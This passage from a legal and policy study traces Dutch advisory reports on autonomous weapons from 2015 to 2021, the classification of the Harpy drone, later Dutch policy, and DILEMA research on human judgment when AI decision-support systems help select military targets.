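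Software makes a single review before purchase less useful. If the supplier updates the program that recognises radar signals, the weapon in service differs slightly from the one the AIRCW examined. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapon reviews already covers weapons that a state modifies after approval, so in principle the state should review the new version. A weapon that keeps learning in the field is harder to review, because it may never have a finished version. Under the 2015 committee's strict standard, nobody should use such a weapon once its behaviour becomes unpredictable.

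The 2021 report includes a more practical model by the Asser Institute, with reviews during both development and procurement, followed by continued monitoring once the weapon is in use. However, monitoring can serve as a review only if someone decides in advance which changes are large enough to require taking the weapon out of service until reviewers have examined it again.

### The change of course in 2021

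*Autonome wapensystemen*, another joint report by the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the CAVV, is dated 3 December 2021. Jan Broeks, another retired lieutenant general, chaired the committee that prepared it. Three members of the 2015 committee returned, but Gill did not, and the new committee did not list him among the experts it consulted. The listed experts included Boutin and two of Gill's collaborators, Paul Ducheine and Hans Boddens Hosang, and an endnote cites a book of essays in Gill's honour. These links do not make the report evidence of Gill's own views.

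The two bodies had seen no need for new rules in 2015, but in 2021 they asked the government to pursue an explicit ban on developing and using fully autonomous weapons, preferably in a new protocol to the CCW. They also asked it to pursue further international regulation of semi-autonomous weapons. They pointed to the growing number of states and armed groups working on such weapons, and feared that private companies would set the standards if states did not. But they said the Netherlands needed semi-autonomous weapons and urged it to invest in them. As in 2015, they advised against a moratorium, for much the same practical reasons.

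The CAVV and the AIV proposed criteria for regulating semi-autonomous weapons. Far-reaching autonomy is easier to accept in a system that only shoots down incoming missiles than in one that kills people, and it should be limited to short operations in small areas with few civilians. A weapon should switch itself off if it malfunctions or exceeds its planned time or area. Operators should be able to watch it remotely and intervene. The ICRC wanted to ban all autonomous attacks on people, but the two Dutch bodies would allow them against combatants and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, as long as humans retained meaningful control.

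The 2021 report expresses less confidence about accountability than its predecessor. It acknowledges that an autonomous weapon may cause harm for which no individual is legally liable, because each person involved did their own job properly. It also says that courts probably could not often blame the developers, who work far from the battlefield and whose weapons have been through extensive tests.

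The report therefore suggests that states consider strict responsibility, under which a state pays for the damage whether or not it was at fault. The airport controllers' families would not have to show that anyone had been careless, and states would have a reason to demand better weapons. Space law already has such rules, but states would need a new treaty for autonomous weapons. The proposal is the most direct answer in either report to accidents for which nobody is to blame. However, it would not cover harm from lawful attacks on military targets, so the family of a civilian killed in a proportionate strike would receive nothing. Claimants would also still need to find a court that could hear their case and enforce its judgment.

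### The Harpy under the two reports

The 2021 report's call for a ban looks like a reversal partly because the vocabulary changed. The report keeps the earlier definition of an autonomous weapon but no longer describes human control in terms of loops. Instead, it divides weapons into semi-autonomous ones, over which people can have meaningful control, and fully autonomous ones, over which they have none. The line between the two categories is unclear, as the Harpy shows.

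| Classification | Deciding test | Result for the Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 report | People deploy the weapon, but nobody can stop the attack after launch | Autonomous; lawful use is possible |
| 2021 report, category borrowed from a French ethics committee | The weapon cannot change its own criteria or start using lethal force without human intervention | Semi-autonomous; regulated |
| 2021 report, highest of five levels of autonomy | The weapon selects and attacks targets without further human involvement after activation | Fully autonomous if the test is taken literally; banned |

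The 2021 report names the Harpy as an example of the French category, so its proposed ban was evidently not meant to cover that weapon. A few pages later, however, the report adopts Noel Sharkey's five-level scale, as developed by Amoroso and Tamburrini, who had called the 2015 approach too permissive. It declares weapons at the highest level incompatible with IHL, and the description of that level fits the Harpy almost exactly.

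If the French category defines what is banned, the ban adds little in substance, because the 2015 committee and the cabinet had already rejected weapons without meaningful human control. A treaty would make that position binding, which matters for other states, but it would not cover existing weapons like the Harpy. If the five-level scale defines what is banned, the two bodies reversed their position and called for a ban on a weapon they had used in 2015 as an example of acceptable autonomy.

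Their argument for the ban, that fully autonomous weapons cannot independently apply distinction, proportionality and precautions, does not resolve this. A Harpy cannot do so either, but in 2015 the committee did not consider that an obstacle, because people apply the rules before launch. Both accounts therefore depend on whether decisions before launch are enough to count as control, and the 2021 report contains two different answers to that question.

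The proposals for regulation are a bigger change than the ban. The 2015 committee was satisfied with a guide to existing law. The later criteria would make it harder to use some weapons that the ban does not cover, because an operator would have to be able to watch the weapon and intervene, which is difficult if nobody can recall it.

### The Dutch position since 2021

The government kept its earlier language at first. A week after the new report, in a written exchange between Boswijk and Kamp (2021), *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA) aan de Minister van Defensie*, the defence minister again rejected fully autonomous weapons in advance and referred to the cabinet's 2016 letter.

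Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), the foreign and defence ministers, gave the full response in their *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives*. They discussed the slow pace of the CCW talks and the calls to move them to another forum. They also disagreed with how the AIV and the CAVV had used the term "LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems).

A month later the Netherlands joined Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden in a working paper for the CCW. The seven states wanted to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. The proposal follows the structure of the 2021 advice, but its banned category is close to what the 2015 committee had called fully autonomous. A commander who launches a Harpy is part of a chain of command, so the weapon would be regulated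 rather than banned.

In the parliamentary year 2022–2023, the government told the Tweede Kamer that it still saw opportunities for progress despite difficult international relations, and mentioned its organisation of REAIM, an international summit on the responsible military use of AI. The 2022 letter was still the basis of Dutch policy in 2024, according to *Submission in accordance with resolution 78/241*, a paper on autonomous weapons that the Netherlands sent to the United Nations that year.

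## Human judgment when AI helps choose targets, 2016 to 2026

The Dutch approach to autonomous weapons depends on people making sound decisions before launch. Armed forces now use software to help make those decisions. Gill signed a warning about this in March 2026, but most of his publications since 2016 are on related subjects. The detailed work on the issue came from researchers at DILEMA, the project he helped supervise.

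### Gill's publications since 2016

Gill wrote *Some Legal and Operational Considerations regarding Remote Warfare* (2017) with Jelle van Haaster and Mark Roorda. According to its abstract, remote warfare ranges from the bombing of factories in the Second World War, through intercontinental missiles, to drones and cyber operations. The three take it as agreed that IHL covers the newer methods and look for places where its meaning is unclear.

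Remote control differs from autonomy, because a drone's pilot may sit on another continent and still choose every target. The *Research handbook on remote warfare* puts Gill's chapter in the part on remotely piloted vehicles and cyber weapons and covers autonomous weapons in a separate part, so the chapter is weak evidence of what he thinks about autonomy.

The study group that Gill chaired for the International Law Association came closer to the subject. It began meeting in 2012 and looked at the challenges of new weapons, among other things. In 2015 it set up working groups on military objectives, proportionality and precautions, and their work became the final report. That choice of topics helps explain why the report has much on how a commander should judge a strike but little on autonomous weapons.

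The title of Terry Gill's cyber warfare chapter, revised in 2021, refers to precautions, proportionality and the notion of "attack", but it is not evidence of his views on machines that choose targets.

In *The Jus ad Bellum Anno 2040* (2022), Gill set out to make tentative predictions about the law on the use of force based on political and technological trends. Erskine and Miller describe one such trend in *Computer says, "war"* (2026). They expect AI to influence whether states go to war, either through automated self-defence, such as an instant response to a cyber attack, or through programs that advise leaders. Contractors working with American special forces have reportedly tested programs that predict enemy attacks. A government might treat such a forecast as proof that an attack was imminent, but the government would still have to meet the rest of Gill's necessity test.

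The 2026 book that Gill edited with Paul Ducheine, Peter Pijpers and Marten Zwanenburg covers AI more explicitly. *Introduction to A Research Agenda for Military Law* (2026) groups AI with cyberspace and outer space. Klonowska and Kwik's chapter, *Artificial intelligence in contemporary conflicts and the future of military law* (2026), proposes five subjects for research: how states review and verify AI systems, the role of private companies, the interaction between people and machines, patterns in targeting, and how enemies adapt.

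The four editors' post on Articles of War is the closest Gill has come to stating his own position. The editors ask how operators, commanders and developers share responsibility. They also consider weapon reviews under Article 36 too narrow a response, because decision-support systems bring wider risks to compliance and transparency. They call for research on human control but do not propose how much control a commander needs. The post is good evidence that Gill shares these concerns, but it does not show how he would resolve them.

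### The DILEMA project

DILEMA began in September 2020, the month Gill gave up his Amsterdam chair. According to the Asser Institute, the researchers wanted to know how military AI could support soldiers' critical judgment without replacing it. They asked why human involvement is essential for certain functions, where it matters most for legal compliance and accountability, and how engineers can design systems to ensure it.

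Bérénice Boutin, a senior researcher at the institute, led the project. Gill supervised it with Tom van Engers, a professor at the University of Amsterdam who also worked for the Dutch research organisation TNO. The partners included the Dutch defence ministry, the NATO Office of Legal Affairs, the defence company Thales Nederland and PAX, a critic of the 2015 report.

*Designing International Law and Ethics into Military AI (DILEMA)*, the Asser Institute's description of a project that ran until the end of 2024, warns that technology built to assist a decision may in fact replace human judgment. This can happen even when a person approves every attack.

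### A target list with an estimate of civilian harm

Suppose the commander who was considering one ammunition depot now has a program that compares satellite images, intercepted calls and truck movements across a whole province. It lists 38 buildings, each with a confidence score and an estimate of civilian deaths. Building 17, for example, has a score of 92 per cent and an estimate of two to four dead. The commander has an hour, or about a minute and a half for each building. A person selects each target, so none of the weapons is autonomous in the 2015 committee's sense.

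The commander's judgment nevertheless plays a smaller role. The program selected which buildings came up for discussion. Its estimate also supplies one side of the proportionality assessment, and if it relies on mobile phone signals, it may miss children who have no phone. To ask about this, the commander would need to know where the number came from and have time to pursue it. People also tend to trust what a computer produces (automation bias), and an officer who wants to reject an entry may have no competing evidence to cite.

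Even an accurate program can produce a target list that is mostly wrong. Suppose the province has 2,000 buildings, of which 20 are depots. The program finds 18 of the depots and wrongly flags 20 of the other 1,980 buildings. It has classified almost 99 per cent of the buildings correctly, yet more than half of the 38 entries on its list are wrong. The commander needs to know the share of wrong entries, even though the supplier could truthfully advertise the overall accuracy.

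A program that draws up the target list and the estimates does much of the work in the second, third and fourth phases of the targeting process. People can remain in the wider loop while contributing less and less to it, which is a serious problem for the 2015 committee's reliance on human decisions before launch.

### Proportionality and human agency

Taylor Woodcock, a doctoral researcher at DILEMA, examined the legal side of this problem in 2023. She distinguished programs that recommend an answer, such as "this attack would be proportionate", from programs that only supply information, such as the number of people in a street.

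Woodcock thinks programs that recommend an answer are unfit for assessing proportionality. A machine-learning model assesses a new case by how well it fits patterns in past data, whereas the law requires each attack to be assessed in its own circumstances. The model works with quantities, which cannot settle how civilian deaths compare with military advantage. A reasonable commander's sense of what is excessive comes from training, experience and the shared practice of an armed force. The assessment also involves valuing human life, which she thinks a machine cannot do because it is neither sentient nor mortal.

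The first of these arguments is the most vulnerable to technical progress. Woodcock was writing about models that match patterns, but users can now give a language model a description of one strike and get a discussion of its circumstances. The argument about valuing life does not depend on how well a machine performs, but it will persuade only people who think the law governs how a commander reaches a decision as well as how much harm results.

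The main point in dispute is whether the law requires a human decision to select and engage a target. In the Asser Institute's *Interview PhD researcher Taylor Woodcock* (2023), Woodcock starts from the premise that international humanitarian law presupposes human agency. The lawyer Eric Talbot Jensen, whom she cites, had pointed out that states do not agree on this requirement. He saw no legal basis for restricting weapons merely because they use machine learning.

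The wording of the proportionality rule gives Woodcock some support. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on the harm the attacker expects, not on how many people eventually die, so someone has to form an expectation before the attack. But a commander could do this by relying on a program with a good record, as commanders rely on human analysts. Her case is therefore stronger against a program that declares an attack proportionate than against one that estimates casualties.

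She is more cautious about programs that only supply information. They may fail in conditions that differ from their training data, which war constantly produces. They can also repeat the biases of the people who collected and labelled the data. In the University of Amsterdam interview *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), Woodcock describes a program that seemed very good at telling wolves from dogs but turned out to be looking for snow in the background. A targeting program might similarly learn to treat middle-aged men on a certain road as fighters. Usually nobody can see which feature a program is relying on.

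Woodcock wants commanders to have at least a basic grasp of how the system works, an explanation of why it produced a particular result, and a justification for how they used it. She does not expect them to understand every technical detail. Courts and military investigators would need the same information afterwards. The commander with 38 buildings and an hour could hardly meet this standard for each building, so in practice the standard would limit how many targets a headquarters can approve.

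In January 2023, six DILEMA researchers, including Boutin, Woodcock and Klonowska, made recommendations to policymakers in the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military*. They wrote that meaningful human control had helped to frame the early debate on autonomous weapons but could not capture how people and AI systems influence each other. They preferred human agency, which covers how people perceive a situation, set goals and deliberate as well as what they decide. Gill, who had accepted meaningful human control as the test in 2015, was not one of the six, so the statement does not show that he changed his mind.

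The statement departs less from the 2015 committee's work than this suggests. It also treats design and regulation before deployment as ways in which people exercise agency. It accepts that AI can improve lawful decision-making and does not propose a ban on decision support. It calls for people to define precise criteria for identifying human targets, and for states to conduct Article 36 reviews of AI used in targeting and keep monitoring it in service. The 2015 committee discussed such reviews for weapons, and the statement extends them to software that does not itself fire weapons.

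They also recommend evaluating how humans and machines work together, rather than comparing the performance of one with that of the other. This is sensible, since a good program may still make a tired officer careless. But it is harder to follow than their other recommendations, because an army that wants to know whether a system protects civilians must at some point compare officers who use it with officers who do not.

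### The doctorates

DILEMA produced two doctorates in March 2026, and Gill supervised neither. Zwanenburg supervised both theses, with Boutin as co-supervisor. Van Engers was the other supervisor of Woodcock's *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), according to the University of Amsterdam's *Mens-machine-interacties in machine learning* (2026). Thilo Marauhn was the other supervisor of Klonowska's *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026).

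Klonowska interviewed military practitioners in the United States and the Netherlands and found that bringing AI into their work was slow and difficult, despite the promise of faster and better decisions. Developers constantly retrain and adjust the systems, and some software engineers do so at the front. She calls this "tinkering" and argues that it makes flaws look temporary, so users come to accept them, and that it shifts what commanders regard as a reasonable basis for an attack.

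Klonowska's findings on confidence scores apply to the list of 38 buildings. Armed forces struggle to interpret the scores, and some have tried setting a fixed threshold so that users reject the system less often. She warns that a score does not translate directly into the legal concept of doubt. The 92 per cent for building 17 is the program's confidence in its own label, and users who don't know how the program performs in that province can infer little from it about whether the building is a depot.

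She finds that AI may make compliance harder or easier. A program may misidentify targets, but it may also trace the indirect effects of an attack and so broaden the assessment of proportionality.

Woodcock considers attacks on the wrong target, which are not necessarily unlawful if the mistake was reasonable. AI systems normally make errors, but a commander often cannot foresee a particular one. Each error may then pass as a reasonable mistake, even though the system keeps producing them. She wants commanders to keep "space to hesitate", which the speed of AI can take away.

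Klonowska's idea of "reasonable reliance" is a partial answer. She expects commanders to ask whether it is reasonable to rely on this system in this situation. The commander in the example may be unable to know that building 17 is a dairy, but could know that about half of such lists are wrong, and would then need further evidence before attacking anything on them. The 2015 committee reasoned similarly about the Harpy. But someone must first measure the error rate in the field. In *AI's mistakes in warfare* (2026), a University of Amsterdam interview, Klonowska says that such mistakes take time to discover in war, and that armed forces usually cannot test updated systems adequately.

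Gill and van Engers supervised a related thesis by Jonathan Kwik, who received his doctorate with distinction in February 2024, according to the University of Amsterdam's *H.C.J. Kwik, 1993*. The university's records do not list it as a DILEMA thesis, although Kwik also worked with Tomasz Zurek, a computer scientist on the project. Kwik's *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies* (2024) covers which extra precautions these weapons require, when a commander should prefer them to other weapons, and when someone is criminally liable for the harm they cause. Kwik also drew up flowcharts to help commanders comply with IHL. Like the 2015 committee, he assumes that autonomous weapons can be used lawfully under the right conditions.

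*'Autonomous' Weapons and Human Control* (2021), a chapter that Gill did not write in the book of essays in his honour, is even closer to the committee's reasoning. It argues that people can control the effects of force through decisions before, during and even after the use of a weapon, and that the debate has focused too much on the weapon itself.

### The 2015 forecasts after ten years

The committee, whose ten-year horizon ended in October 2025, predicted most firmly that weapons would be unable to tell civilians who take part in hostilities from those who do not. Armed forces have since begun to use AI for a related task. Klonowska describes programs that predict people's behaviour and affiliations from sources such as social media and intercepted conversations. The use of these programs does not prove that their predictions are accurate. Affiliation is also a poor substitute for the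 legal test, because the farmer who has put away his mortar may still telephone his old comrades every week.

The committee was also right to expect rapid progress in recognizing objects. Computer vision can now identify tanks, warships and military compounds, as well as schools and hospitals. In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves over the last stretch to a target an operator has picked, so jamming the radio link no longer stops them. Because a person still selects the target, even the stricter proposals for human control would allow such drones.

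On proportionality, the committee expected computers to estimate casualties and people to weigh them against the military advantage. Decision-support systems formally preserve that division. The best-known examples are the programs Israel has used in Gaza to recommend targets. The committee also expected people to keep taking most precautions. Klonowska objects that the law requires only feasible precautions, and an armed force that works at very high speed leaves itself no time for more. A commander should not be able to escape a duty this way, because if the pace is a choice, slowing down is itself a feasible precaution.

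The forecasts thus held up better than the conclusion the committee drew from them. It reasoned that people would have to apply the law because machines could not. Armed forces have instead adopted systems whose limits they do not fully understand and kept a person to approve the results. Language models now help draft operational plans, so AI has reached even the early phases of targeting. In March 2026 Klonowska said of the systems in use that only the aspirations were advanced. That judgment applies to what armies had fielded, and newer models may be able to do more.

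The committee's point that much of the technology comes from civilian companies has become more important. Erskine and Miller report that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI agreed in late 2024 to supply AI models for American defence and national security. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. As Klonowska points out, IHL binds states and not these companies, but the companies' design choices affect whether a soldier can comply with it. She cites a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the use of the company's model in targeting operations.

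### The UN talks

States still disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new law. The ICRC (2024) says they do, and that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful. In 2022 Argentina, the Philippines and eight other delegations proposed a roadmap towards a new protocol to the CCW. In 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and five allies submitted draft articles based on existing IHL. An attacker assessing proportionality under these articles would consider which civilians may be in the area while the weapon operates, and how well the weapon performs. This is close to the Dutch committee's idea of control before launch.

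The CCW's members asked their expert group to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Even if the group agreed on the elements, states would still have to negotiate a treaty, and any one of them can block the result under the consensus rule.

The talks also concern weapons that select and engage targets. Woodcock noted in 2023 that the talks had not covered proportionality in decision-support systems, and she thought these systems were less likely to face new international rules. According to Klonowska, no binding treaty explicitly governs their development, purchase or use. A commander who receives a list of 38 buildings therefore has only the general rules of targeting for guidance.
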